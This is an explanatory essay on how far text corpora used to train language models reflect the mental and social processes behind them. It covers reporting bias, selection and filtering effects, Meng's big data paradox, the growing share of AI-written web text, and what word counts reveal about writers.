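# Whether text corpora can reveal the cognitive and social processes that produced them

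## What does it mean to call a text corpus a sample of human thought and behaviour?

A text corpus is a collection of texts. Linguists compile corpora to describe how people use a language. AI developers compile far larger ones, mostly from the web, to train language models. These models assign probabilities to the next piece of text given what came before. People wrote most of these texts as part of some other activity, such as reasoning, arguing, bargaining or complaining. A corpus can look like a sample of those activities, but researchers disagree about how much of them a statistical learner could recover from the text alone.

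A corpus might contain this short review of an electric kettle: "Leaked from the first day. Do not buy." For the review to get there, someone had to buy the kettle, notice the leak and judge it a fault in the product. The buyer also needed a reason to write, perhaps to warn strangers or embarrass the seller, and had to choose these words over others. Then a website published the review, its moderators left it up, a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) saved the page, and someone assembling the corpus kept the copy. This chain of mental and social causes is the text's generating process. Anything that influenced the text but is not written in it, such as a wish to embarrass the seller, is a latent variable.

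The same words can also come from quite different processes. A one-star review may come from a dissatisfied customer or from a competitor, and the text can be the same in both cases. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, analysed more than 13 million reviews posted on Trustpilot in 2023 and 2024. Some were verified, meaning that Trustpilot had linked them to a confirmed purchase or experience. In the week after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices, the average rating in unverified reviews fell relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star reviews. The effect was modest, and new models accounted for most of it. The researchers think the likeliest explanation is that some firms use AI to write bad reviews of their competitors. Their evidence comes from timing, and they did not show that any particular review was machine-written.

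### How a language model learns from a corpus

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Formally, this is the conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). Multiplying the probabilities of each successive token in a text gives the probability of the whole text. During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make similar continuations more probable. This process, called next-token prediction, requires no labels for who wrote a text or why.

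Developers build current AI systems in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They collect and clean data, then train a base model on it (pre-training). In post-training, they train the base model further on chosen examples, or with rewards for good answers, to turn it into an assistant or a better problem solver. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training as adjusting the assistant's responses to fit its developers' preferences. Those preferences come from outside the original corpus, so a base model is a cleaner test of what a model can learn from text alone.

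### Andreas's model of where texts come from

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formalizes the relation between writers and corpora using the belief-desire-intention model, an account of action developed by the philosopher Michael Bratman. In this model, the world is in one of many possible states. An agent has beliefs, which can be represented as probabilities over those states, and desires, which rank possible future states. The agent uses both to form an intention about how to act. Some intentions are communicative, meaning that the agent wants to convey something so that other people will act in a way that serves the agent's desires. The paper then describes how a corpus arises in three steps.

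1. A population supplies an agent with beliefs B and desires D, with probability p(B, D).
2. The agent forms a communicative intention I, with probability p(I | B, D).
3. The agent puts the intention into words, producing an utterance U, with probability p(U | I).

For the kettle, B includes the belief that it leaks, D the wish that other people avoid it, I the plan to convey a low opinion, and U the two sentences. The corpus contains only U. Summing over everything hidden gives the distribution that a learner can observe:

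p(U) = Σ p(U | I) · p(I | B, D) · p(B, D), over all values of B, D and I.

Andreas describes a language model as "just a smoothed version of this distribution". Smoothing is necessary because a corpus is finite and most long sentences occur in it once or never. A model that copied the observed frequencies would give every new sentence zero probability, so training has to assign some probability to texts that nobody has yet written.

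The sum also shows why recovery is hard. Angry reviews may become more common because more kettles leak, which changes p(B, D), or because disappointed buyers have become more willing to complain, which changes p(I | B, D). Either change can raise the share of angry text by the same amount.

Andreas tested the idea on a miniature corpus whose hidden states he knew. In an imaginary encyclopedia, A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. The three types are equally common. Each article has one author, carries no byline, and lists ten propositions its author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small neural network to predict them one token at a time. Of the articles the trained network produced, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only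 an O-type author, close to the equal thirds of the original. A simple classifier identified the author's type in 98% of fresh articles from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time.

The encyclopedia's articles contradict one another, but each follows from one author's beliefs, and a network that tracks those beliefs predicts the rest of the article better. The tracking was easy because the design used three sharply distinct types of author whose only goal was to list what they believe. Andreas grants that real writers' beliefs and goals are far too complicated for such lists. The network also doesn't hold either set of beliefs itself, since it can produce an A-type article and then a B-type one that contradicts it.

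Real texts can also involve several minds. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write. In it, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. The latent variables here include Linda's ignorance, David's ambition and the aims of the story's implied author.

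### Text without an intention, and meaning without text

Andreas calls the three steps a simplification that leaves out emotion and other aspects of a writer's mental state, which also shape text. The steps omit text that people produce with no particular communicative intention, and automatically produced text that cannot be described in terms of intentions at all.

The automated part has grown rapidly since 2022. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors on 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected statistically for the detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, against almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. It is highest, at 27.5%, on the least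 connected sites, such as those of small businesses and clubs, and lowest, at 11.6%, on the most central ones. These figures include pages that a person wrote and a program polished as well as pages that no person composed, so they do not measure how much text lacks a human intention. They do mean that the process that produces a recent web corpus often includes an earlier language model, whose typical phrasing affects how a person's intention is put into words.

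Even when a person has written every word, part of the meaning may lie elsewhere. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, add a further variable to the picture: the context C that speaker and listener share, from the room they are in to what they said a minute ago. Context affects both what a speaker means, M, and how much the speaker bothers to say. The uncertainty about meaning that remains once one has seen only the utterance splits into two parts:

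H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(M | U, C) is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who shares the context, and it is usually small, since people mostly understand each other. I(M; C | U) is the information about the meaning that the context would add to the words. Cheng and Cotterell prove that the sum of these two terms limits how accurately anything computed from the utterance alone can recover the meaning, however much text went into training.

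They tested the cap on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can drop a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, so "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?", and they had done so in a fifth of the lines. The calculated cap on accuracy in naming the intended pronoun was about 93%. A crude rule that used the pronoun when it was present and otherwise guessed "I" reached 85%, and classifiers built on six language and vision-language models did not do much better. The models were small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones might come nearer the cap. Each line was also classified without the lines around it. In a long document, earlier sentences supply some of the context, so the loss should be smaller, though the text would still omit whatever the speakers could see.

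### From the written text to the training file

Andreas's three steps end when the words exist. A corpus needs more: someone has to publish the text, an archive has to store it, and the corpus-builder's filters have to let it through. If "kept" stands for surviving all of this, the model learns from

p(U | kept) = p(U) · p(kept | U) / p(kept).

Selection is any step that makes some people, events or texts more likely than others to enter the corpus. It can favour whole groups of writers, and it can also change what a given text is evidence of. Suppose a kettle has 100 one-star reviews, 80 from buyers and 20 from a rival firm, and the platform deletes 15 of the rival's. Buyers wrote 80% of the original reviews and 94% of the 85 that remain, so each remaining review is more likely to be from a buyer than it was before the deletions, even though its text has not changed.

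Trustpilot reports removing about 6% of reviews as fake, most of them detected automatically. Lerman and colleagues could study only the reviews that remained, a limitation they acknowledge. Attacks on competitors may outnumber self-praise because firms prefer to attack, or because Trustpilot is better at catching self-praise.

Developers of language models filter the text again, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions methods for reducing harmful content, removing duplicates and balancing topics and sources. These steps can improve a model but also remove information about behaviour. If ten thousand people repost the same joke and the filter keeps one copy, the corpus no longer shows how popular the joke was.

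### Representing a population and revealing a mechanism

A text corpus can be a sample in two senses. It can represent a population, as a poll of a thousand voters represents millions, or it can carry information about a mechanism, as a blood sample helps a doctor find out how something in the body is working. A corpus may do one of these well and the other badly.

Corpus linguists usually use "sample" as pollsters do, to mean part of a population that represents the whole. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) define a corpus as a sample of texts from a variety of language. A variety is a population of texts defined by who produced them, in what social setting and when, such as novels by Scottish women in the twentieth century. On this view, every corpus represents some variety, however poorly and even if its compilers never chose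 one, and a language model trained on the corpus is a model of that variety. Trott therefore argues, in *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, that a demand for "representative" training data must specify what the data should represent. A mixture of Wikipedia, newspapers and social media represents a different population from a set of late-night telephone calls.

The members of these populations are texts, not people or thoughts. Grieve and colleagues use "text" broadly to include conversations and speeches. A perfect sample of kettle reviews would support conclusions about kettle reviews, but we would need a further argument to draw conclusions about the opinions of kettle owners, most of whom may never write a review.

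How well a sample represents a population is also a poor guide to whether it reveals a mechanism. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* (Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani, 2025) makes this point about medical trials, and it applies to reviews too. Suppose that a leak lowers a kettle's rating more when the kettle is expensive, and that nearly all buyers choose cheap kettles. A random sample of reviews gives the right average effect of a leak, but it contains too few expensive kettles to show that price makes a difference. A sample in which half the kettles are expensive gets the average wrong but shows that the effect depends on price, provided that the prices were recorded. Which sample is better depends on whether the aim is to describe the market or to understand how buyers rate kettles.

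Sikorski and colleagues add a harder case, in which two causal structures could produce observations with exactly the same probabilities. In one, changing A changes C, while in the other, A and C vary together but A has no influence on C. A larger sample of passive observations therefore cannot show which structure is correct.

### Prediction, hidden states and mechanism

Three claims about language models follow from these distinctions. Each is stronger than the one before, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

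The weakest claim is that a model can predict the text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a neural network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict each next byte, roughly a single character. It reached 1.12 bits per byte, which means it gave the correct next byte a probability of about 46% on geometric average. That figure measures how well the network predicts the text but doesn't show how it does so.

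A stronger claim is that a model can infer a writer's mental state from the text. Radford and colleagues found that one of their network's 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was favourable, although they had not given the network any ratings. A simple threshold on this unit sorted film reviews from another website, IMDB, into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, and fixing the unit's value changed the sentiment of the reviews that the network generated. Andreas interprets this as evidence that the network recovered part of a writer's communicative intention. That part is the attitude the writer meant to express, which may not be the writer's real attitude if the review is paid or malicious.

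The strongest claim is that a model has recovered the mechanism by which people produced the text. For product reviews, the model would have to capture how experience, expectation and motive combine into a judgement, well enough to work out what someone who reviewed a kettle would have written if it had cost twice as much. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) treats corpora as "structured indirect evidence" of physical, mental and social processes, and argues that predicting unseen text well does not establish that a model has recovered the rules by which one hidden state of those processes led to the next.

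One reason for caution is that a sentence's probability depends on many things at once, including grammar, word frequency, length, memory limits and plausibility. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a higher probability than the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the second uses rarer words. Still, they point out that linguists have only ever had people's performance to go on, and have inferred mental structure from it by comparing sentences that differ in one respect, a method that also works on language models. But a linguist can ask a speaker about a new sentence, while a model is trained only on sentences that people happened to write. Experiments on the trained model mainly reveal the model's own structure, and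 tell us about the writers' only by inference.

A model that had learned only to predict text could imitate the kinds of writing in its corpus, but its predictions about people in circumstances unlike the writers' might be wrong. A model that had also learned the cognitive and social processes that produced the text could predict how people would reason and act in situations nobody has yet written about.

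## Whose writing, and which parts of life, does a corpus contain?

The people and events in a corpus can differ greatly from those in the world, partly because people choose whether to write and what to write about before any website, crawler or filter is involved. Of a thousand people who buy the same electric kettle, for example, most might never write about it, while a few write about it often. They might mention a leak but leave out the hundreds of mornings when the kettle worked.

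### Who writes, and how much

People who cannot read, or who have no internet access, write almost none of the web. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) cites a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people, almost half the world, have no internet access, though that number has been falling. The least developed countries are the least connected. Fewer people there can read and write, and AI companies find it harder to collect what they do write. A disproportionate share of training text comes from societies that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic), and *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) traces this slant to the same causes.

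People who are online also differ in how much they write. Most large language models are trained partly on Common Crawl, an archive of more than 300 billion web pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), younger men produced a disproportionate share of the archive's text.

A corpus also gives more weight to people who write more. Suppose that of the thousand kettle owners, 950 write nothing, 45 write one comment each, and five enthusiasts on a kitchen forum write twenty each. The enthusiasts then wrote 100 of the 145 comments in the corpus, so a model that learns to predict these comments mostly learns how the enthusiasts write. Few web pages identify their author reliably, so a corpus-builder can't easily give each person equal weight.

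People who never write still appear in corpora because others write about them. An aid agency's report may describe how a farmer decides what to plant, but the agency's staff chose the words, and the report includes the farmer's reasoning only as they understood it.

### What writers choose to mention

In conversation, people tend to give as much information as the listener needs and no more, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. Someone who has bought yellow bananas just says "bananas", since the listener will assume the colour, but may well mention it if they are green. Writers likewise tend to leave out the obvious and mention the unusual, which is known as reporting bias. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme examined this bias in 2013 by counting phrases in large collections of text. They warned that how often texts mention something is a poor guide to how often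 it occurs.

Bananas are a real example. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google Books, a huge collection of scanned books whose make-up shifts over time. That makes it about 4.3 times as frequent. Two things together produce this ratio:

mentions of green ÷ mentions of yellow = (green bananas ÷ yellow bananas) × (chance of mentioning green ÷ chance of mentioning yellow).

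If one banana in ten is green and the rest are yellow, the phrase counts imply that writers are about 39 times as likely to mention the colour of a green banana as that of a yellow one. But the counts combine how common each colour is with how often writers mention it, so a learner could not tell from the counts alone whether green bananas are common or merely worth mentioning.

To measure the bias across many objects, Paik and colleagues asked online workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours. They then sorted the objects into those with a single typical colour (carrots and spinach), those with a few (apples), and those that can be any colour (shirts). Writers state the colour least often where the reader can already guess it. In Google Books, they put a colour directly before the name of a single-colour object in 5.6 of every 100 mentions, on average,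 compared with 20.3 for objects that can be any colour. The colour they mentioned most often was the typical one for only 43.9% of single-colour objects.

The language models that Paik and colleagues tested picked up the bias in the text and did no better than these counts. RoBERTa predicted the typical colour for 42.9% of single-colour objects and GPT-2 for 40.4%, even though the researchers tried several wordings and kept each model's best result for each object.

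Larger models mostly overcame this bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the same objects. After seeing five worked examples, the largest GPT-3 model named the right colour for 82.3% of single-colour objects and the largest PaLM model for 80.8%. Without examples, they scored 71.2% and 53.0% respectively. The examples may have helped by making clear what kind of answer was wanted.

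Across all 521 objects, the correlation between GPT-3's answers and people's judgements rose steadily from 0.25 in the smallest version of the model to 0.62 in the largest. The correlation between its answers and the Google Books counts rose from 0.42 to 0.57, then slipped to 0.56. Beyond a certain size, therefore, the models were no longer just reproducing which words appear next to each other.

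How they did it is less clear. Liu and colleagues point out that longer passages may state the typical colour outright, and larger models may be better at memorising those passages. A model could also learn that "most bananas are" introduces a typical colour, while "a green banana" may describe an unusual one. Either way, the information was in the text, and the bias only made it harder to find. Colour is an easy case because somebody has probably written down the usual colour of nearly every common object, whereas many everyday habits may have no such record.

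Events are harder than colours. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested five base models on pairs of sentences, checking which sentence in each pair the model assigned a higher probability. Some pairs included an impossible event, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Others included an event that was only unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

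The models scored the possible event higher than the impossible one in 93% to 98% of pairs, close to the 100% for people's ratings. For pairs with a likely and an unlikely event, they scored the likely one higher in only 74% to 84% of cases, compared with 95% for people and 50% for guessing. Within these pairs, the models' scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with people's ratings of how plausible each event was.

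Reporting bias would produce this pattern. Impossible events, such as a laptop buying a teacher, are rare in text as well as in life. Unlikely events, such as a boy tutoring his nanny, may be overrepresented in text because they make better stories than likely ones. But Kauf and colleagues found that surface features of the sentences also affected the scores, so reporting bias may not explain the whole gap. The gap was smaller in larger models but remained in the largest they tested, which had 30 billion parameters. Current models are far larger, and both experiments suggest that size helps.

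### What websites publish and crawlers copy

Much of what people write, such as private messages, emails and notes to themselves, rarely reaches a public website. Common Crawl does not copy pages that require a login, which excludes a lot of social media. Pages behind a paywall are probably underrepresented too, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). A web corpus may therefore contain many arguments between strangers on open forums and very few between married couples, even though arguments between married couples may be more common.

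Most pages that a crawler reaches come from obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues grouped the sites in Common Crawl by centrality, meaning how many well-linked sites link to them. The most central group, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, supplied 2.7% of the pages with a reasonable amount of text in August 2026, while the two least central groups supplied 70.5%. Those two groups consist of the sites of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, including a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant.

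Web corpora contain the words of many ordinary people, who often wrote them for a particular purpose. For example, the owner of a dog-walking service writes a website to attract customers. The website may reveal what the owner thinks customers want to hear, but very little about how the owner sets prices or deals with a dog that bites.

Copying distorts the record further. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of ten corpora, found large amounts of duplicate, machine-made and low-quality text. About half of the documents in one corpus, RedPajama, were duplicates. If fifty websites reprint a press release, its author counts fifty times as much as someone whose page nobody copied. Removing the duplicates corrects this but hides how popular the text was.

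Multilingual corpora also depend on programs that guess what language each page is in, and the guesses can be wrong. In *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (2024), people rated paragraphs from several web corpora. About one in five paragraphs from mC4, a large multilingual corpus, was in the wrong language or was not entirely running text. The amount of text filed under a language can therefore exaggerate how much its speakers have contributed.

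### What filters remove

Developers rarely train on a raw crawl, which is full of menus, spam and pornography. To filter it, they often train a small classifier to recognise text that resembles a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, and keep the pages that score well. Alternatively, they fit a small language model to the trusted source and keep the pages it predicts well. Both methods measure quality by similarity to the trusted source, so they also discard good writing by people who write differently from its authors.

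*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages linked from Reddit favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. It also warns that filtering removes minority dialects and languages with little text online, partly because language-identification programs often fail to recognise them. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that open training corpora often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language, the varieties of English that many Black Americans speak. Earlier work had shown that the list of blocked words used to clean C4, a popular corpus made from Common Crawl, removes a disproportionate amount of text in these varieties.

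Filters for harmful content select by subject as well as by writer. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four of them on English sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. Two are word lists, one of sexual vocabulary and one of slurs, and two are trained models, Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT.

Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention people who are not transgender. It flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1% of them and HateBERT 0.4%. The list of slurs flagged sentences that mention transgender people slightly less often than those that mention others. The developer's choice of filter therefore strongly affects which groups disappear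 from a corpus. These percentages exaggerate how much text about these groups is lost overall, because they exclude sentences that none of the four filters flagged.

Stranisci and colleagues then asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged. The researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure would probably be lower for flagged text in general. It still suggests that crude filters remove many harmless sentences.

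Harmful sentences are also evidence about people. People insult and threaten one another when they quarrel, and a corpus without these exchanges makes human conflict look more polite than it is. A developer who wants a courteous assistant has good reason to remove them, but doing so discards evidence of how quarrels escalate.

### Why a larger corpus stays biased

It is natural to hope that errors like these average out in a corpus of trillions of words. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, explains why they do not. Suppose that a population has N members and that a dataset records n of them. We want the average of some quantity over the whole population, such as how satisfied people are with their kettles, but we can calculate it only for the members on record. The difference between the recorded average and the true one is exactly

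error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity, which measures how much people differ. The square root depends on how much of the population the dataset covers, and is zero when it covers everyone. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between the quantity and being recorded, where each recorded person counts as 1 and everyone else as 0. It is zero if satisfied and dissatisfied owners are equally likely to write reviews, and negative if dissatisfied owners are more likely to, in which case the reviews understate satisfaction.

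To derive the formula, let f = n/N be the share of the population on record. The recorded average differs from the true one by the covariance between being recorded and the quantity, divided by f. A covariance equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and being recorded, coded as 1 or 0, has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)). Substituting these gives the formula in the form ρ × σ × √((1 − f)/f). It holds however people came to be recorded, as long as the recorded values are true.

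Random sampling works so well because it makes ρ tiny, typically about 1/√N. When people select themselves, nothing keeps ρ that small. To show the cost, Meng calculates how large a random sample would have the same typical error as a self-selected dataset. The answer is approximately

f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ².

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Data from a large survey suggested that ρ was about −0.005 for saying one would vote for Donald Trump. If 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, answered such a survey (f = 0.01), the formula would give 0.0101/0.000025, so their answers would estimate Trump's support about as accurately as those of 404 people chosen at random.

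Such a small correlation is easy to produce. In an evenly divided electorate, it arises if 0.95% of one candidate's supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The survey would then put that candidate's support at 47.5% instead of 50%. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million respondents is about 0.06 percentage points, so the real error is around forty times what a careless analyst would report. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

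Wider coverage helps less than one might expect. Suppose that a million people own a kettle, half of them are satisfied, and 10% write a review. If 8.5% of the satisfied owners write one and 11.5% of the others do, ρ is −0.05. The 100,000 reviews put satisfaction at 42.5%, and they are about as accurate as a random sample of 44 owners. At the same ρ, reviews from half of all owners would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. In discussing Meng's result, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) acknowledges that data from 99% of a population would have almost no error. But when the data are much less complete, even a small bias is very hard to overcome.

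The same reasoning applies to a language model. Among reviews that begin "This kettle is", the share that continue with "great" is an average in which each review counts as one if it continues that way and zero if it doesn't. More reviews from the same website bring the model's estimate closer to the share among reviewers, but reviewers may still differ from kettle owners as a whole.

Nobody can work out ρ from the corpus alone, because everyone in it has been recorded. Finding it takes outside information, such as an election result or a small survey of randomly chosen owners. Meng advises giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests. The value of ρ also depends on the question. Reviews may give a badly wrong estimate of how many owners are satisfied but still be a good guide to the words people use for a leak, if satisfied and dissatisfied owners describe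 leaks in the same way.

### Whose answers a model's answers resemble

If the people who write most of a corpus differ from everyone else, a model trained on it should resemble some populations more than others. Atari and colleagues tested this using World Values Survey answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. The survey covers religion, family, politics, trust and similar subjects. They put the same questions to one of OpenAI's GPT models, collected 1,000 responses to each, and kept 262 questions or other variables for analysis.

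The model's answers were less similar to the average answers of a nation's people the greater that nation's cultural distance from the United States. Across the 49 nations with an existing measure of this distance, the correlation between distance and similarity was −0.70, so distance accounts for about half of the variation in similarity. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and among the furthest from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

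A separate test measured how the model groups things. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people can pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category, or hair with shampoo, because one is used on the other. People in WEIRD societies pair by category more often than people elsewhere. The model's answers to twenty such questions most resembled those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

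Atari and colleagues consider the training text the most likely cause, but their evidence cannot establish this. A nation's similarity to the model also rose with its income per person and level of human development (both correlations were 0.85) and with the share of its people online (0.69). These traits tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. Post-training, which adds preferences from outside the corpus, may also have contributed. On some combinations of questions, the model was unlike any of the human populations, including the WEIRD ones.

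The correlation of −0.70 comes from a 2023 model and may not hold for current ones. Zhou and colleagues later used the same survey to compare five models, including Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The skew matters for anyone who uses a model to imitate survey respondents. It also affects claims about human thought in general, because a process that a model has learned mostly from Americans and Europeans may be one that most people do not share.

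### How much of the web AI now writes

AI-written text also makes it harder to say whose writing a corpus contains. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it makes up about 24% of crawlable pages, and other estimates range from 10% to 50%.

For a Pew essay, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled pages by the date the Internet Archive first saved them. They classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Graphite, a marketing agency, puts the share of new articles written mainly by AI at about 50% in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026).

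| Source | What it counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages in a crawl | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in a crawl, any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
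| Graphite | New English articles and listicles | Early 2026 | 50% |

The estimates differ mostly because each source counted different pages. A crawl contains many pages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, which lowers the share. When Bestvater and colleagues counted only pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, their figure rose from 10% to 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center cautions that these are not a random subset of the web. Graphite's figure is higher still because it covers only articles and lists of at least 100 words, which companies publish in bulk to attract visitors from search engines.

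The two estimates for whole crawls are harder to reconcile, since both draw on Common Crawl and use the Open Pangram detector. Language cannot explain the difference, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others. The estimates probably differ partly because Visokay and colleagues corrected for AI text that the detectors miss, whereas Pew reports the share of pages that its detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

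The sources also seem to disagree about the trend. The AI-written share in Graphite's count has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while the AI-written share of all pages has risen faster since then. If AI wrote a constant half of new pages, its share of all pages would keep growing as new pages replaced old ones, but the growth would slow as the share approached half. The growth has sped up instead, so AI text may be spreading on kinds of pages that Graphite did not count, or sites may be replacing their pages more quickly.

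None of these figures is exact. In Graphite's tests, each of its three detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-written. But those tests used articles written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine, and as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out, many writers now use AI for only part of the work. All four research groups relied at least partly on detectors from one company, Pangram, so a flaw in its methods could affect every estimate.

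AI text changes what a corpus seems to reveal about people. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated and AI-assisted websites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other websites, and scored 107% higher for positive sentiment. Someone tracking the mood of the web could therefore conclude that people had become more cheerful when only the authorship had changed. The comparison did not control for subject matter, however, and AI text may score higher because AI writes more of the advertising, which was already positive. The researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI text and either factual errors or uniformity of style, although most of the Americans they surveyed expected both.

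Word counts have become less reliable evidence in the same way. Bestvater and colleagues report that em dashes are about twice as frequent on web pages as in 2023, and that sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" have nearly tripled. In an older corpus, such changes would have suggested that people had begun to write differently. Now they may mean that people are picking up habits from the AI text they read, or that AI wrote more of the pages, and the counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

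The simplest way to avoid AI text is to use only pages collected before ChatGPT's release, but that excludes nearly everything people have written since. Detecting and removing AI text instead would change whose writing is left. Visokay and colleagues found that AI text is most common on the least connected sites. Pew found signs of it on about 9% of .com pages in early 2026, but only about 1% of university and government pages. Removing all such pages would leave a corpus with proportionally less writing from rabbit breeders and dog walkers, and more from large platforms, universities and governments.

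## What can a text reveal about the person who wrote it?

Researchers can rarely check a conclusion about everyone whose writing is in a corpus, but they can often check one about a single writer. They compare what they infer from the text with information from another source, such as a diagnosis in a medical record, a score on a personality questionnaire or the author's name. Word counts reveal little about a person's character and rather more about whether the person is depressed. The best language models of late 2026 can often name the writer of an unsigned text, provided their training data included enough of that writer's work.

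### Counting words by category

The most widely used tool for this purpose is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that the psychologist James Pennebaker and colleagues developed. Human judges sorted common words into categories such as family, sadness and first-person singular pronouns, and the program calculates the percentage of a text's words that fall into each category. Researchers then test whether people with a certain trait use some categories more than other people do. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* gives the example of using a list of body words, such as "nose" and "hips", to test whether extraverts or introverts talk about the body more.

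In the sentence "I lost my receipt, so I am stuck with my kettle," four of the eleven words, or 36%, are first-person singular pronouns. The sentence also scores 9% for sadness because "lost" is on the sadness list, even though it only means "mislaid" here. The program ignores context, but one such mistake matters less in a long text than in a short one.

Most research on personality and word use measures the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) combined 31 samples with 85,724 people. When people rated their own personality, each trait's strongest correlation with any LIWC category was between 0.08 and 0.14. All 52 categories together explained an average of 5.1% of the variation in a trait, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23.

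Other computational methods do slightly better. Moreno, Martínez-Huertas and colleagues (2021) pooled 23 estimates in *Can personality traits be measured analyzing written language?* and found correlations between predicted and measured traits ranging from 0.26 for agreeableness and neuroticism to 0.30 for openness. If both the trait and the prediction follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 puts about 60% of people in the correct half of the population, compared with 50% by chance.

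Word counts predict observers' ratings of a writer's personality much better than they predict the writer's self-ratings. In the analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues, the same word categories explained 38.5% of the variation in observers' ratings. Of the 260 pairings of a trait with a category, only 20 showed a correlation in both self-ratings and observers' ratings. One possible reason for the difference is that observers form their impressions partly from the words themselves. Moreno and colleagues describe an experiment in which judges read people's essays and then rated the writers' personalities. Word counts could predict ratings like these well even if the judges were wrong about the writers.

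### Depression in Facebook posts and medical records

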